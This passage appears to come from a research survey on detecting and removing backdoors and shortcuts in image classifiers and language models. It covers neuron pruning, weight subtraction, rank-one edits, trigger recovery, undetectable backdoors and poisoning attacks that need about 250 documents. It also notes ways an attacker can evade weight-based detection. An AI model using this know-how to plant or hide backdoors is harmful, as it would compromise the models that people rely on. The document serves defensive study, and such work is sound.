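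A test with handwritten digits shows more directly when the assumption fails. Hakemi and colleagues trained a classifier to tell even digits from odd ones, then tried to make it forget each digit in turn. This worked for every digit except 3. They suggest that 3 was the exception because 8 contains all of its features, so no connection is used only for 3.

### Pruning neurons

Neuron pruning sets a neuron's weights to zero so that it no longer responds to its inputs. *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation* (2026) describes an early method, Fine-Pruning, which removes neurons that are only weakly active on clean inputs and then fine-tunes the network. The assumption is that the backdoor has its own neurons, which are mostly inactive until the trigger appears.

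The toy model satisfies this assumption if a separate neuron carries x₂, because that neuron is always zero on ordinary inputs. This protects it from clean fine-tuning but would lead Fine-Pruning to remove it.

In a real network, many harmless neurons also have low activations on a small clean sample. Wu and Wang (2021), in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, therefore look for neurons that are unusually easy to activate. They multiply each neuron's weights and bias (a constant added to the input sum) by factors close to 1, choosing the factors that most increase the loss on clean images. Backdoored networks fail more easily than clean ones under these changes, and often predict the attacker's label on images without the trigger.

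For example, suppose a backdoor neuron outputs zero unless its weighted input plus its bias is positive. Ordinary images give it a weighted input of 5 and its bias is −5, so it outputs zero until a trigger adds to its input. Increasing the weights by 40% and shrinking the bias by 40% gives 7 − 3 = 4, so the neuron becomes active without the trigger.

To decide which neurons to prune, Wu and Wang give each one a mask m between 0 and 1 that multiplies its weights. They then minimise

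α·(loss with the masks) + (1 − α)·(highest loss with the masks and permitted perturbations).

Here α sets the balance between ordinary accuracy and stability under perturbation. A sensitive neuron raises the second loss, so training lowers its mask, unless removing the neuron would reduce ordinary accuracy too much. After training, the method prunes every neuron whose mask is below 0.2.

A ResNet-18 has only 4,810 masks to train, compared with about 11 million weights, which helps explain why 500 clean images were enough. Across six attacks on CIFAR-10, attack success fell by an average of 96.4 percentage points and clean accuracy by 1.5. After Fine-Pruning, an attack that blended its trigger into the whole image still succeeded 65.4% of the time, perhaps because Fine-Pruning pruned only the last convolutional layer.

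Neurons unrelated to the backdoor can also be sensitive. When Wu and Wang searched for the worst perturbation in ten steps instead of one, attack success for the blended trigger rose from 0.5% to 31.3%. They explain that when large perturbations are allowed, a more thorough search makes too many neurons look suspicious.

In later tests, some attacks also still worked after the method was applied. Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2022) report in *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness* that one attack on CIFAR-10, whose trigger moved every image to the next label instead of a single target, still succeeded 86.2% of the time. On Tiny ImageNet, a larger collection of photographs, an attack whose trigger was a slight warping of the image still succeeded 87.0% of the time. The CIFAR-10 results need some caution, because the paper lists identical figures for this method and another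 repair on three of the seven attacks.

### Pruning without data

Zheng and colleagues also look for sensitive parts of the network, but they use only the weights. A trigger is a small change to the image that causes a large change in the output, so they assume that the channels responding to it amplify their inputs unusually strongly. A channel is a group of units in a convolutional layer that share the same weights.

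A program calculates the largest factor by which each channel's weights can stretch any input. It then prunes channels whose factor is more than a set number of standard deviations above the layer's average, usually three for CIFAR-10. This took less than three seconds on an ordinary processor. The average success rate of seven attacks fell from 98.7% to 2.8%, and accuracy on clean inputs fell by 0.7 percentage points.

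About 10% of attacks still succeeded in the two hardest cases. One used a different trigger for each image. The other was a clean-label attack, which adds the trigger only to training images that already belong to the target class. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the responsible channels stand out less in such a network.

The best threshold also varied between types of network. One type needed a threshold of about nine standard deviations, which did not work for the others. An owner with no data cannot check whether the chosen threshold has removed the backdoor or harmed ordinary accuracy.

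An attacker who knows the rule could also try to avoid it. In a network whose only operation between layers is setting negative values to zero, halving a channel's incoming weights and bias and doubling its outgoing weights halves the channel's score without changing the network's outputs. Khilar similarly warns that when a rule for detecting triggers from weights depends on the weights' size, an attacker can adjust that size.

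### Subtracting a change in the weights

The remaining approach does not look for a particular component. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, fine-tune a copy of the model to show more of the unwanted behaviour, record how every weight changes, and subtract that change from the original:

θ_new = θ − λ(θ_tuned − θ).

Here θ stands for all the original weights, and λ controls the strength of the subtraction.

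To make the language model GPT-2 Large less toxic, Ilharco and colleagues first trained a copy on toxic comments, which raised its share of toxic outputs from 4.8% to 57%. Subtracting the resulting change in weights from the original model lowered the share to 0.8%. Perplexity on ordinary text, a measure of prediction error, rose only from 16.4 to 16.9. Fine-tuning on non-toxic comments did worse on both measures, with 1.8% toxic outputs and a perplexity of 17.2.

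They also subtracted eight image recognition tasks, one at a time, from a version of CLIP. Average accuracy on the removed task fell from 64.8% to 19.0%, while accuracy on ImageNet fell from 75.5% to 72.9%. Subtracting a random vector of the same size in each layer lowered ImageNet accuracy just as much but barely changed accuracy on the target tasks.

*Backdoor Vectors* (2025) defines the change a backdoor makes as the difference in weights between the backdoored model and one trained for the same task without the backdoor. Subtracting exactly this change requires the clean model, and an owner who had that model could simply use it. *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition* (Abdelraheem, Favero and colleagues, 2025) instead estimates the change by training the backdoored model further on triggered images with the attacker's label, which strengthens the backdoor. The resulting change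 in the weights is then subtracted from the backdoored model.

They assume that the weight changes for clean and triggered inputs are separate, so that subtracting the triggered change affects only triggered inputs. This assumption is false in the toy model. Starting from (1, 3), training on the triggered input with an exaggerated target of 6 gives (2, 4), because both weights rise equally. Subtracting 1.5 times this change from the original weights gives (−0.5, 1.5), which corrects the triggered output but makes the ordinary one wrong. Including ordinary examples in the training would give (1, 5) instead, and subtracting 1.5 times that change would give the ideal weights (1, 0).

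Large pretrained models seem to separate the two better. Abdelraheem and colleagues tested CLIP-based classifiers with three triggers on each of three image datasets. Attack success fell from over 91% to below 2% in every case, and the models kept 95% to 99% of their clean accuracy. They chose the strength of each subtraction by searching over possible values.

The strength of the edit can decide whether it is selective. *Platonic Task Arithmetic* (2026) subtracted tasks from image models using changes learned in other models. At half strength, accuracy fell by 23.0 points on the removed task and by 1.0 and 1.7 points on two control tasks. At full strength, it fell by 35.2 points on the removed task and by 4.5 and 6.7 points on the controls. Beyond full strength, accuracy on all three tasks fell together.

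Subtraction is also risky when the unwanted behaviour resembles one worth keeping. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that adding such changes together relies on different tasks changing the weights in nearly perpendicular directions, and subtraction presumably does too. Ilharco and colleagues found this to be roughly true of most pairs of tasks. The main exceptions were similar tasks, such as two that involve reading digits, so subtracting one could damage the other.

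A related experiment with refusals shows the same lack of precision. *C-ΔΘ* (2026) trained one copy of a language model to refuse certain harmful requests and another to comply, then used the difference between their weights to make the original model refuse. At matched rates of refusing harmful requests, changing the whole model this way almost always caused more refusals of harmless requests than editing only a small set of components.

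## What each method must know about the fault

The repairs described so far require very different amounts of information about the fault. An owner can run clean fine-tuning on a model without suspecting a fault, but needs the trigger before deleting a direction. An owner may know three things about a fault: that it exists, which input feature drives it, and which weights carry it. A hospital may notice that its skin classifier misses too many cancers without suspecting that the coloured patches are the cause. Nauta and colleagues knew about the patches, but not which weights responded to them.

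| Repair | What it must know about the input feature | How it chooses where to act |
|---|---|---|
| Clean fine-tuning | Nothing | Usually trains the whole network |
| Overwrite fine-tuning | The trigger or shortcut | Usually trains the whole network |
| Rank-one edit of Yang and colleagues | A corrupted image and a cleansed copy | A program estimates the best layer |
| Direction deletion (NEEDLE) | The trigger and how to insert it | Fixed range of layers |
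| Subtracting a change in the weights | Examples that show the unwanted behaviour | Changes all the trained weights |
| Neuron pruning of Wu and Wang | Nothing | A program looks for sensitive neurons |

Most edits therefore require knowledge of the feature. They also act in a particular place, which researchers usually choose by default, by estimate or by trying several options, and seldom because they have established that the fault is there.

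NEEDLE does not need the poisoned training data, but Kim and colleagues assume that another method has already found the trigger. They also describe fine-tuning methods that do not require a known trigger. One, BEEAR, searches for changes to the model's internal representations that bring out unwanted responses, then trains the model to respond safely despite those changes. Another, CROW, penalises inconsistency between layers. How well these methods work varies across models and attacks. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) instead targets unknown backdoors through internal mechanisms that different backdoors share.

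### Separating the method from the knowledge

A direct edit may remove a backdoor that clean fine-tuning does not. The two methods differ in how they compute the change to the weights and in whether they use knowledge of the trigger, so the result alone can't show which difference mattered.

In the toy model, removing the fault requires knowing the trigger. Clean fine-tuning fails because its training data doesn't contain the trigger, but gradient training on both triggered and ordinary inputs reaches the same weights as the best rank-one edit.

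A fair test gives both methods the same information about the fault, as Kim and colleagues do by including overwrite fine-tuning in their comparison. Comparing an edit that uses the trigger with clean fine-tuning, which doesn't, can still show whether finding the trigger is worth the effort, but not whether editing is a better way to use it than fine-tuning.

### Reading a trigger from the weights

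Khilar's experiments, from November 2026, cover both finding a trigger and using it. The method looks for a token that the fine-tuned model's early layers have learned to treat specially, and it never runs the suspect model:

1. The program subtracts the weights of a trusted reference model from those of the suspect. This gives a difference ΔW for each matrix that receives a layer's input.
2. For every token in the vocabulary, it takes the vector x that normally enters the layer for that token, as measured in the original base model, and calculates the length of ΔW x.
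3. It makes the same measurement on pairs of clean fine-tuned models, then expresses each token's result as a number of standard deviations above the clean average.
4. It takes each token's highest score across the scanned layers and reports the top-ranked token, ignoring punctuation and very short fragments.

The third step is essential because fine-tuning tends to amplify the same directions whatever the model is learning. The raw scores from two unrelated clean models correlated at 0.78. On three triggers tested both ways, the method found a trigger token every time with this step and never without it.

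Khilar fixed the procedure in advance and then tested it on new triggers. In all 14 ordinary backdoored models, from two model families, the top-ranked token was part of the trigger phrase. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", "ledger" ranked first out of 49,152 candidates. The owner needs the base model and about five clean fine-tuned versions of it, but no poisoned examples and no reason to suspect a backdoor. However, an attacker who knows the method can evade it without weakening the backdoor.

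### Editing on the recovered token

Khilar then applied a rank-one projection on the recovered token to layers 0 to 5. If k is the token's vector, a projection of this kind replaces a matrix W with

W′ = W − (Wk)kᵀ / ‖k‖²,

so that W′k = 0 and the layer no longer responds to k. Direction deletion limits what a layer can write, whereas this edit limits what it can read. The formula is the earlier rank-one edit with a target value of zero and the identity matrix in place of C, so it has no statistics to protect other tokens whose vectors overlap with k.

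The table gives averages for 17 backdoored models covering five trigger designs. To pass, a repaired model needed an attack success rate below 0.10, ordinary accuracy within 5 points of its original level on two kinds of prompt, and perplexity within 5%.

| Repair | Attack success | Clean accuracy | Perplexity | Models that passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.87 | 25.31 | – |
| Edit on the top-ranked token | 0.14 | 0.82 | 25.59 | 14 |
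| Edit on the top three tokens | 0.30 | 0.61 | 26.63 | 6 |
| Edit on a random token | 0.65 | 0.84 | 31.19 | 0 |
| Subtracting a general tendency to agree with users | 0.03 | 0.67 | 25.40 | 0 |
| One epoch of clean fine-tuning | 0.99 | 0.87 | 25.36 | 0 |

Most of the attack success that remained after the edit came from mistakes in finding the trigger. Mean attack success was 0.14 with a standard deviation of 0.32, because the edit usually either worked or failed completely. In two models the scan chose the wrong word, and the averages for their trigger designs imply that the backdoor stayed at or near full strength in both. One word was "phase", from a harmless decoy phrase in the training data. The other was "capital", and editing on it apparently also destroyed the model's ability to answer ordinary questions about capitals, since average clean accuracy for its group of five models fell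 from 0.88 to 0.71.

Direct editing may also require knowing which token in the trigger phrase to edit on. For the trigger "Zenith protocol:", editing on "protocol" removed the backdoor, but editing on "Zen" left it intact and damaged ordinary accuracy, because the vector for "Zen" overlaps with those of ordinary tokens.

The random-token result shows that some of the fall in attack success comes simply from disturbing the early layers. The random-token edit also raised perplexity by 23%, although an edit using another random token raised it by 3.6% in a later experiment.

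Clean fine-tuning did far worse than the edit, but it did not use the recovered token. Khilar makes a fairer comparison with a simple input filter that deletes the same token from every prompt. Across six models with different triggers, the mean attack success rate was 0.05 with the filter and 0.10 with the edit. The filter did as well as the edit in four models, better in one (0.23 against 0.59) and slightly worse in one (0.07 against 0.00). It also preserved clean accuracy slightly better (0.88 against 0.86).

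Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from knowing the token. The edit's remaining advantage is that it is copied with the weights, whereas every user would have to run the filter. The baselines do not include overwrite fine-tuning with the recovered token, so the experiment does not show whether that would have worked as well.

These results come from one synthetic task and one kind of planted behaviour, in models with at most 0.5 billion parameters. Khilar developed the method on the triggers used in the 17 models, so those models are weaker evidence than the 14 later successes that the method can find triggers.

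### Where a behaviour appears and where to change it

The scan finds weights that changed in response to the trigger, but those weights are not necessarily what makes the backdoor work. When Khilar restored every scanned weight to its value in the base model, attack success remained at 0.97. Restoring layers cumulatively from the first removed the behaviour only after 7, 9 and 15 layers in three models. No block of four layers was necessary for it. In another model, training had accidentally destroyed the backdoor, yet the scan still ranked a trigger token first.

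A rank-one edit to six layers can succeed where restoring all the scanned weights fails, probably because restoring the weights removes only what fine-tuning added to them. The early layers still process the token as the base model did, and other layers can still detect it. The projection stops the edited layers from responding to the token at all.

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) found a similar gap for facts. It used causal tracing, the method that had motivated the choice of layers in ROME. Causal tracing adds noise to the subject of a prompt, such as "Paris", so that the model can no longer answer correctly. It then restores the original activations in a few layers and measures how much of the answer's probability returns. A large recovery suggests that those layers carry the fact.

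Hase and colleagues traced 652 facts in GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters, to estimate which layers stored them, then edited each fact at several layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in how well ROME's edits worked, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%. At layer 6, ROME's default, edits were slightly less successful for facts that tracing located there more strongly (correlation −0.13).

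ROME's average success score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. But tracing also explained little for other editing methods, for measures such as success on reworded prompts, and when the task was to erase a fact instead of replacing it. In the main comparison, it explained at most another 3.2% of the variation for any combination of task and method. Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact, so an edit in one layer can override information from another. They caution that they tested only short factual prompts and models of up to 6 billion parameters.

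Yang and colleagues try to avoid this problem with a layer score that estimates the effect of the edit itself rather than where the model carries the information.

*LLM Forensics* (2026) examines backdoored models that continue English text in French or German after a trigger. The study used sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that break activations down into simpler features, to look for the mechanism. Some features separated triggered prompts from other prompts almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the behaviour. Suppressing certain features in the residual stream stopped the language switch. A feature that reliably detects a trigger may therefore be the wrong one to delete.

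Later work suggests that location matters more if the goal is to prevent the old behaviour from returning. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) agree with Hase and colleagues about methods that trace effects on the output. They found that training only the components those methods select often worked no better than training the whole model. They instead looked for the layers where the model retrieves a fact. For facts about athletes, they trained simple classifiers to predict each athlete's sport from the activations, and chose the layers across which accuracy rose sharply.

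Fine-tuning only the feed-forward parts of those layers made changes that held up better when the researchers turned the prompts into multiple-choice questions. The edited models also recovered less of the old knowledge when the researchers retrained them on half of the edited facts and tested them on the other half. Hase and colleagues had mainly measured whether the new answer appeared. The two results are compatible if an edit in any of many places can change the answer, but an edit in most of those places leaves the old information recoverable.

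In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) tested unlearning methods on information whose location in the weights they knew. They trained language models of 1 and 7 billion parameters on invented personal details, and training on each group of profiles could change only its own random 5% of the eligible weights. Leading unlearning methods suppressed the details in the models' outputs but mostly missed the weights that held them, and attacks could bring the details back. A simple gradient method that used the true location erased them much more thoroughly.

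This is good evidence that knowing the right weights would help. But the training procedure created this well-defined location, so a natural shortcut or an ordinary backdoor may not have one. Khilar's restoration experiment suggests that some backdoors lack such a location.

### Recovering a trigger by running the model

Other methods find triggers by running the suspect model. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, rely on the tendency of backdoored language models to memorise their poisoned training examples. Their scanner works in four steps:

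1. It gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and generates text under 510 different settings. A backdoored model often reproduces whole poisoned examples, including the trigger.
2. It collects strings that recur in these outputs.
3. It places pieces of those strings before ordinary prompts and scores their effects. A trigger tends to make the output more predictable and different from the usual answer, while the rest of the prompt pays it little attention inside the model.
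4. It tests whether any of the ten best candidates substantially changes the model's behaviour.

The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models that repeated a fixed hostile sentence after a trigger, with no false alarms among 13 clean models. It also detected five of the six models that wrote insecure code. The search does not require knowledge of the planted behaviour, but the final test depends on the type of behaviour. For the code models, Bullwinkel and colleagues used a program that checks for security flaws.

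They also found that part of a trigger can activate a backdoor. In one model with 270 million parameters, single tokens from a five-token trigger worked about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the original trigger could also elicit harmful responses. Backdoors are therefore easier to detect, since the scanner does not need the exact phrase, but repairs are harder to check, since a filter, an edit or a set of overwrite examples based on one phrase may miss other inputs with the same effect. The owner should also test variants of the recovered trigger.

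Some triggers have no fixed wording. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) trained a backdoor that responds to obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter but not to the topic alone. When they tested the memorisation approach on a backdoor of their own, they found only weak evidence that the model had memorised the poisoned examples.

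An alternative is to train a public model to reproduce the suspect's activations on ordinary prompts. Those prompts are unlikely to include the trigger, so the public model does not learn the backdoor, and the two models should differ most on prompts that activate it. For the Harry Potter backdoor, the difference was 204 standard deviations above the average for harmless prompts when the trigger was present, but only 3.7 above it on near misses. An owner who does not know the trigger will mostly see the weaker signal, from prompts on related subjects, and must work out the exact trigger from those prompts.

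### Finding shortcuts from heat maps

A shortcut is often easier to find because the owner's data contain it. Attribution methods can produce a heat map showing which parts of an image contributed most to a prediction. If the map for a skin photograph highlights a coloured patch instead of the lesion, the model may be using the patch as a shortcut.

Checking thousands of heat maps by hand is slow. Yang and colleagues cite SpRAy, a method that analyses the heat maps of many training images together to find Clever Hans behaviour. The name comes from a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's body language. Grouping similar maps can reveal a repeated pattern, such as attention to the same corner of many photographs.

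A person still has to decide whether the highlighted feature is a legitimate clue. A map shows where the evidence is in the image, but not always what it is. If it highlights a lesion, the network could be using the lesion's shape or an artificial colour cast that covers it. The method also requires images that contain the feature, so it is much less useful for a backdoor, whose trigger is absent from ordinary photographs and can't appear in their heat maps.

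Once the owner has found the feature, most edits also require a cleansed sample, which is a copy of the image with that feature removed. Painting skin over a coloured patch is fairly simple, but it is harder to remove a shortcut such as the background or the lighting without changing anything else in the picture.

### Backdoors that no test can find

*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) shows how a malicious trainer can plant a backdoor in a large class of networks. Even someone with all the weights and unlimited computing power could not reliably detect it, because the weights have almost the same probability distribution as those of an honestly trained network. The backdoor lets its owner take any input and find a very different one that produces an unusually similar output. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody without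 the backdoor can find such pairs efficiently.

These proofs rule out reliable detection, but a method that doesn't need to find the backdoor first might still remove it. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) cites research on such defences.

Kaneko also argues that backdoors installed through the labels of poisoned training data differ from ones an attacker constructs directly. Let V(x) be the rule that decides whether input x contains a trigger. If information about V enters training only through the labels, then a training procedure that installs the backdoor has learned V from those examples. A defender with the same number of labelled examples could run the same procedure and learn V about equally well. If V is too hard for any efficient procedure to learn, an attacker cannot install the backdoor this way.

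Kaneko tested the argument on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using sequences of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. In one version, the trigger was a number of at least 512 in a secret position. After training with 10,000 triggered examples, the attacker's models told triggered sequences from ordinary ones with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models with 85% to 93%. In the other version, the trigger depended on a secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers, and both sides' models stayed at about 50%, which is chance. The attacker's models had memorised many of their training examples but had not learned a rule that worked on new ones.

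Khilar presents the recovery of trigger tokens as a practical instance of Kaneko's claim. Kaneko's theorem assumes that the defender already has representative examples labelled as triggered or ordinary, and it concerns reconstructing the rule, not removing the behaviour. An owner with that many triggered examples could already use them for overwrite fine-tuning, but obtaining them is harder. Kaneko tested whether such examples could be obtained for triggers that required several strings to appear together. The test used an existing trigger-recovery method to propose inputs and the backdoored model's responses to label them. The resulting examples were good enough for triggers of up to eight strings. With ten strings, most runs failed to reconstruct the rule to within 5% error, even with 10,000 examples.

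## How many examples each method needs

An owner who has found the trigger or shortcut still needs examples for the repair, and these can be laborious to make. The skin image archive contains thousands of photographs with coloured patches, but someone has to paint over each patch by hand to make a cleansed sample. Yang and colleagues' rank-one edit is meant to reduce this work. In most of their tests, it did better with one cleansed sample than fine-tuning did with 20.

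### Backdoors in image classifiers

Yang and colleagues planted backdoors in ResNet-18 classifiers by blending a Firefox logo into a small share of the training images and labelling those images as the first class. They tested a static version of the edit, which always changes the final layer, and a dynamic version, which picks a layer in each round. For fine-tuning, they trained only the last convolutional layer.

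The other three repairs in the table come from earlier work. Neuron patching prunes neurons linked to the trigger. P-ClArC estimates the direction of the unwanted feature and removes it from the activations. A-ClArC adds the feature to the activations of other classes during further training, so that the feature no longer predicts any one class.

| Repair | Cleansed samples | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 attack success | ImageNet accuracy | ImageNet attack success |
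|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 93.67 | 99.94 | 69.05 | 87.24 |
| Fine-tuning | 1 | 90.83 | 73.07 | 65.95 | 79.91 |
| Fine-tuning | 10 | 91.57 | 30.14 | 68.66 | 33.73 |
| Fine-tuning | 20 | 91.58 | 13.22 | 68.42 | 21.86 |
| Neuron patching | 20 | 89.70 | 12.19 | 65.59 | 13.81 |
| P-ClArC | 20 | 89.97 | 6.21 | 65.42 | 8.09 |
| A-ClArC | 20 | 92.53 | 6.32 | 67.17 | 8.73 |
| Static edit | 1 | 92.93 | 2.57 | 67.87 | 3.01 |
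| Dynamic edit | 1 | 93.65 | 1.34 | 66.77 | 1.61 |
| Dynamic edit | 20 | 93.61 | 0.26 | 68.84 | 0.12 |

On CIFAR-10, the dynamic edit with one sample beat fine-tuning with 20 on both accuracy and attack success. On ImageNet, the same edit removed the backdoor more thoroughly than fine-tuning on ten samples but lowered accuracy by 2.28 points. Fine-tuning lowered accuracy by 0.39 points and left the backdoor working on a third of triggered images. The static edit lowered accuracy about half as much as the dynamic one and left attack success at 3.01%, so some owners might prefer it. With 20 samples, the dynamic edit beat every version of fine-tuning on both measures.

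Fine-tuning on one sample reduced accuracy by 2.84 points on CIFAR-10 and 3.10 points on ImageNet. Yang and colleagues limited accuracy loss to 3 points for both fine-tuning and the edit, so the limit may have stopped fine-tuning before it could remove the backdoor.

A second trigger, a Phoenix logo, was harder to remove from the ImageNet classifier. The dynamic edit with one sample left the attack success rate at 6.15%, the static edit left it at 15.24%, and fine-tuning on 20 samples left it at 20.23%.

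The repair was also less complete when the trigger varied, though one image still covered much of the variation. Yang and colleagues trained a classifier on logos at four levels of visibility, then repaired it with a single corrupted image. Attack success afterwards ranged from 5.17% to 7.91%. In a similar test with logos in different positions, it was 6.36% for the position in the repair image and about 9% for the three others they list. The tables do not show how much the results depend on which image the owner uses, which presumably matters most when there is only one.

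### Shortcuts in image classifiers

For the shortcut tests, Yang and colleagues added the logo to some of the first class's training images, half in CIFAR-10 and 60% in ImageNet, without changing the labels. The table gives accuracy on images of that class without the logo, and how many points higher it was with the logo.

| Repair | Cleansed samples | CIFAR-10, no logo | CIFAR-10 gap | ImageNet, no logo | ImageNet gap |
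|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 94.42 | 5.58 | 81.25 | 10.41 |
| Fine-tuning | 10 | 88.22 | 11.40 | 64.58 | 10.41 |
| Fine-tuning | 20 | 88.97 | 10.65 | 64.58 | 10.41 |
| P-ClArC | 20 | 16.89 | 0.23 | 8.32 | 2.59 |
| A-ClArC | 20 | 76.77 | 2.57 | 75.66 | 6.59 |
| Static edit | 1 | 96.65 | 2.23 | 81.25 | 6.25 |
| Dynamic edit | 1 | 94.29 | 1.86 | 81.66 | 4.17 |
| Dynamic edit | 20 | 94.30 | 0.12 | 81.25 | 2.08 |

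Fine-tuning on ten samples roughly doubled the CIFAR-10 gap between accuracy with and without the logo, from 5.58 to 11.40 points, because accuracy without the logo fell by about six points while accuracy with it stayed above 99%. P-ClArC, mentioned earlier, nearly closed the gap but left the classifier useless for this class.

The ImageNet gaps are based on very few images. Most of the accuracies are multiples of 1/48, so each test set for this class probably held 48 images. The gap of 2.08 points after the 20-sample edit would then be a difference of one image.

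For the skin images, Yang and colleagues trained a larger type of network, EfficientNet-B4, and used ten samples for the edit instead of one.

| Repair | Cleansed samples | Accuracy without patches | Accuracy with patches | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 61.5 | 87.5 | 26.0 |
| Fine-tuning | 10 | 62.0 | 83.0 | 21.0 |
| Fine-tuning | 20 | 53.0 | 64.5 | 11.5 |
| A-ClArC | 20 | 54.5 | 59.5 | 5.0 |
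| Static edit | 10 | 60.0 | 64.5 | 4.5 |
| Dynamic edit | 10 | 61.0 | 62.5 | 1.5 |

The dynamic edit closed most of the gap by lowering the inflated accuracy on images with patches. Accuracy on images without patches barely changed. All the scores are multiples of half a point, which would fit test sets of 200 images, so the remaining gap is probably about three images.

Ten samples helped less on Waterbirds, where the background is the shortcut. The dynamic edit raised worst-group accuracy from 62.90% to 69.18%, and fine-tuning raised it to 63.12%. Kirichenko and colleagues reached 92.9% on the same dataset by retraining the last layer, although they started from a better network and used many more labelled examples. A few samples may help less here because backgrounds vary far more than copies of a logo do.

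Yang and colleagues also tested a milder fault, in which a network treats an empty block beside a handwritten digit as evidence. They scored this "feature leakage" from heat maps. The dynamic edit with one sample lowered the score from 3.60 to 2.42, which left about two-thirds of the leakage. Fine-tuning on 20 samples lowered it only to 2.93.

### What "one sample" leaves out

The count of one example includes only the cleansed sample. The procedure also needs the matching corrupted image, statistics from many other inputs, labelled data to check accuracy, and someone to choose its settings.

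The matched pair was easy to obtain in the logo experiments because Yang and colleagues had added the logos themselves and had the original of every corrupted image. An owner who finds a suspicious image may have to reconstruct the original. Yang and colleagues argue that a rough idea of where the fault lies is enough, because the edit works on whole images and does not need the trigger's exact outline. The reconstruction still has to remove the trigger without changing much else.

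The statistics go into the matrix C. If each key has 512 entries, inverting C takes at least 512 linearly independent keys, unless the owner adds a ridge term. Each position in a convolutional layer supplies one key, so a layer with 7 × 7 positions gets 49 keys from an image and would need at least 11 images. Neighbouring positions tend to have similar keys, so a reliable estimate would take far more. These images need no labels and are often easy to collect.

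The accuracy check after each round does need labels. With 100 labelled images, an accuracy of 93% has a standard error of about 2.6 points, nearly as large as the permitted loss of 3 points. Reducing the standard error to 1 point takes about 650 images. Testing the same images before and after the edit makes the comparison more precise, so fewer than 650 might be enough, but a single image would be useless.

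An owner who chooses settings by comparing their effect on attack success needs more triggered images. Yang and colleagues varied the settings between tests, using a learning rate of 0.0001 for edits on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, 0.00001 for edits on skin images, and a different limit on accuracy loss for each of the three kinds of test.

Results from BackdoorBench suggest that knowing the trigger can help limit the accuracy lost to pruning. BackdoorBench sets the threshold for Wu and Wang's pruning method using attack success on the test set, which a model's owner could not measure without the trigger. When Xu and colleagues used a rule that ignores attack success, pruning a model with no working backdoor lowered its accuracy by 6.44 points instead of 2.49.

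### Fine-tuning with the same resources

Fine-tuning could use all of these resources too. In the toy model, suppose the owner has the triggered input (1, 1) and its cleansed copy (1, 0), but no labels. The model outputs 1 for the cleansed copy, and the owner can use that as the target for both inputs. Training on both then leads to the weights (1, 0) again.

For a real network, the owner could train the network to respond to the corrupted image more as it responds to the cleansed copy. Training on the images that would otherwise go into C, with the network's original outputs as targets, could help preserve ordinary behaviour. The owner could use the labelled images to decide when to stop training.

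Yang and colleagues do not test a baseline of this kind. Their fine-tuning had the same limit on accuracy loss as the edit, so it used the same labelled data to check that limit, but they do not mention using C or matched activations. They describe the training data only as cleansed samples. If they left out the corrupted versions, the baseline was clean fine-tuning on at most 20 images, and part of the edit's advantage came from having examples of the trigger. More clean examples would not necessarily have made up for that. In experiments by Lubana and colleagues, networks still followed the box after fine-tuning on 2,500 clean images.

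The closest study to a comparison with equal resources is *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, in which Yang and colleagues edited facts in language models by training on a single question-and-answer pair for each fact. Their method outperformed editors such as MEMIT without the precomputed matrices those editors use, and it kept working for up to 100,000 edits. This suggests that fine-tuning does not always need them. But each training run covered many facts, and that variety may have helped to protect the model's other abilities. A repair of one behaviour from one example would lack it. No published study seems to have compared fine-tuning with a rank-one repair of a backdoor or shortcut while giving both methods everything the edit uses.

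### Planting and wearing down backdoors in language models

Researchers have a precise count of the examples needed to plant a backdoor in a language model, but not of those needed to remove one. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The poisoned documents contained a trigger followed by random text, to teach the model to produce gibberish after the trigger. The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 of these documents, but not with 100.

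The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not protect them. In the 13-billion-parameter models, the 250 poisoned documents made up only 0.00016% of the training text. Whether the poisoning worked depended on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the data.

Souly and colleagues tested whether more clean training removes a backdoor. They trained Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, to switch from English to German after a trigger. They then continued ordinary training for at least 1,700 steps of 1,024 sequences each, or about 1.7 million clean sequences. All the backdoors worked almost perfectly at the start. Attack success then fell slowly, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed the poisoned examples into the earlier training. One backdoor weakened faster than another at first but was the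 stronger of the two after 3,000 steps, so a single rate of decay would not describe them. The researchers compared only three mixtures and draw no conclusion about which features of the mixture make a backdoor last.

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) also found that poisoned data with a "declaration-based" design planted backdoors that survived all of a clean post-training process in models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. A "demonstration-based" design produced a much weaker backdoor.

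Examples chosen to oppose the behaviour worked much faster than ordinary text. In an appendix, Souly and colleagues describe further training on German questions with English answers. These examples directly discourage the unwanted German, but training on them is not overwrite fine-tuning because they do not contain the trigger. About 100 examples reduced attack success to below 30% in GPT-3.5-turbo, a commercial model the researchers had backdoored through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. In Pythia, 2,000 examples brought attack success close to zero in 250 steps.

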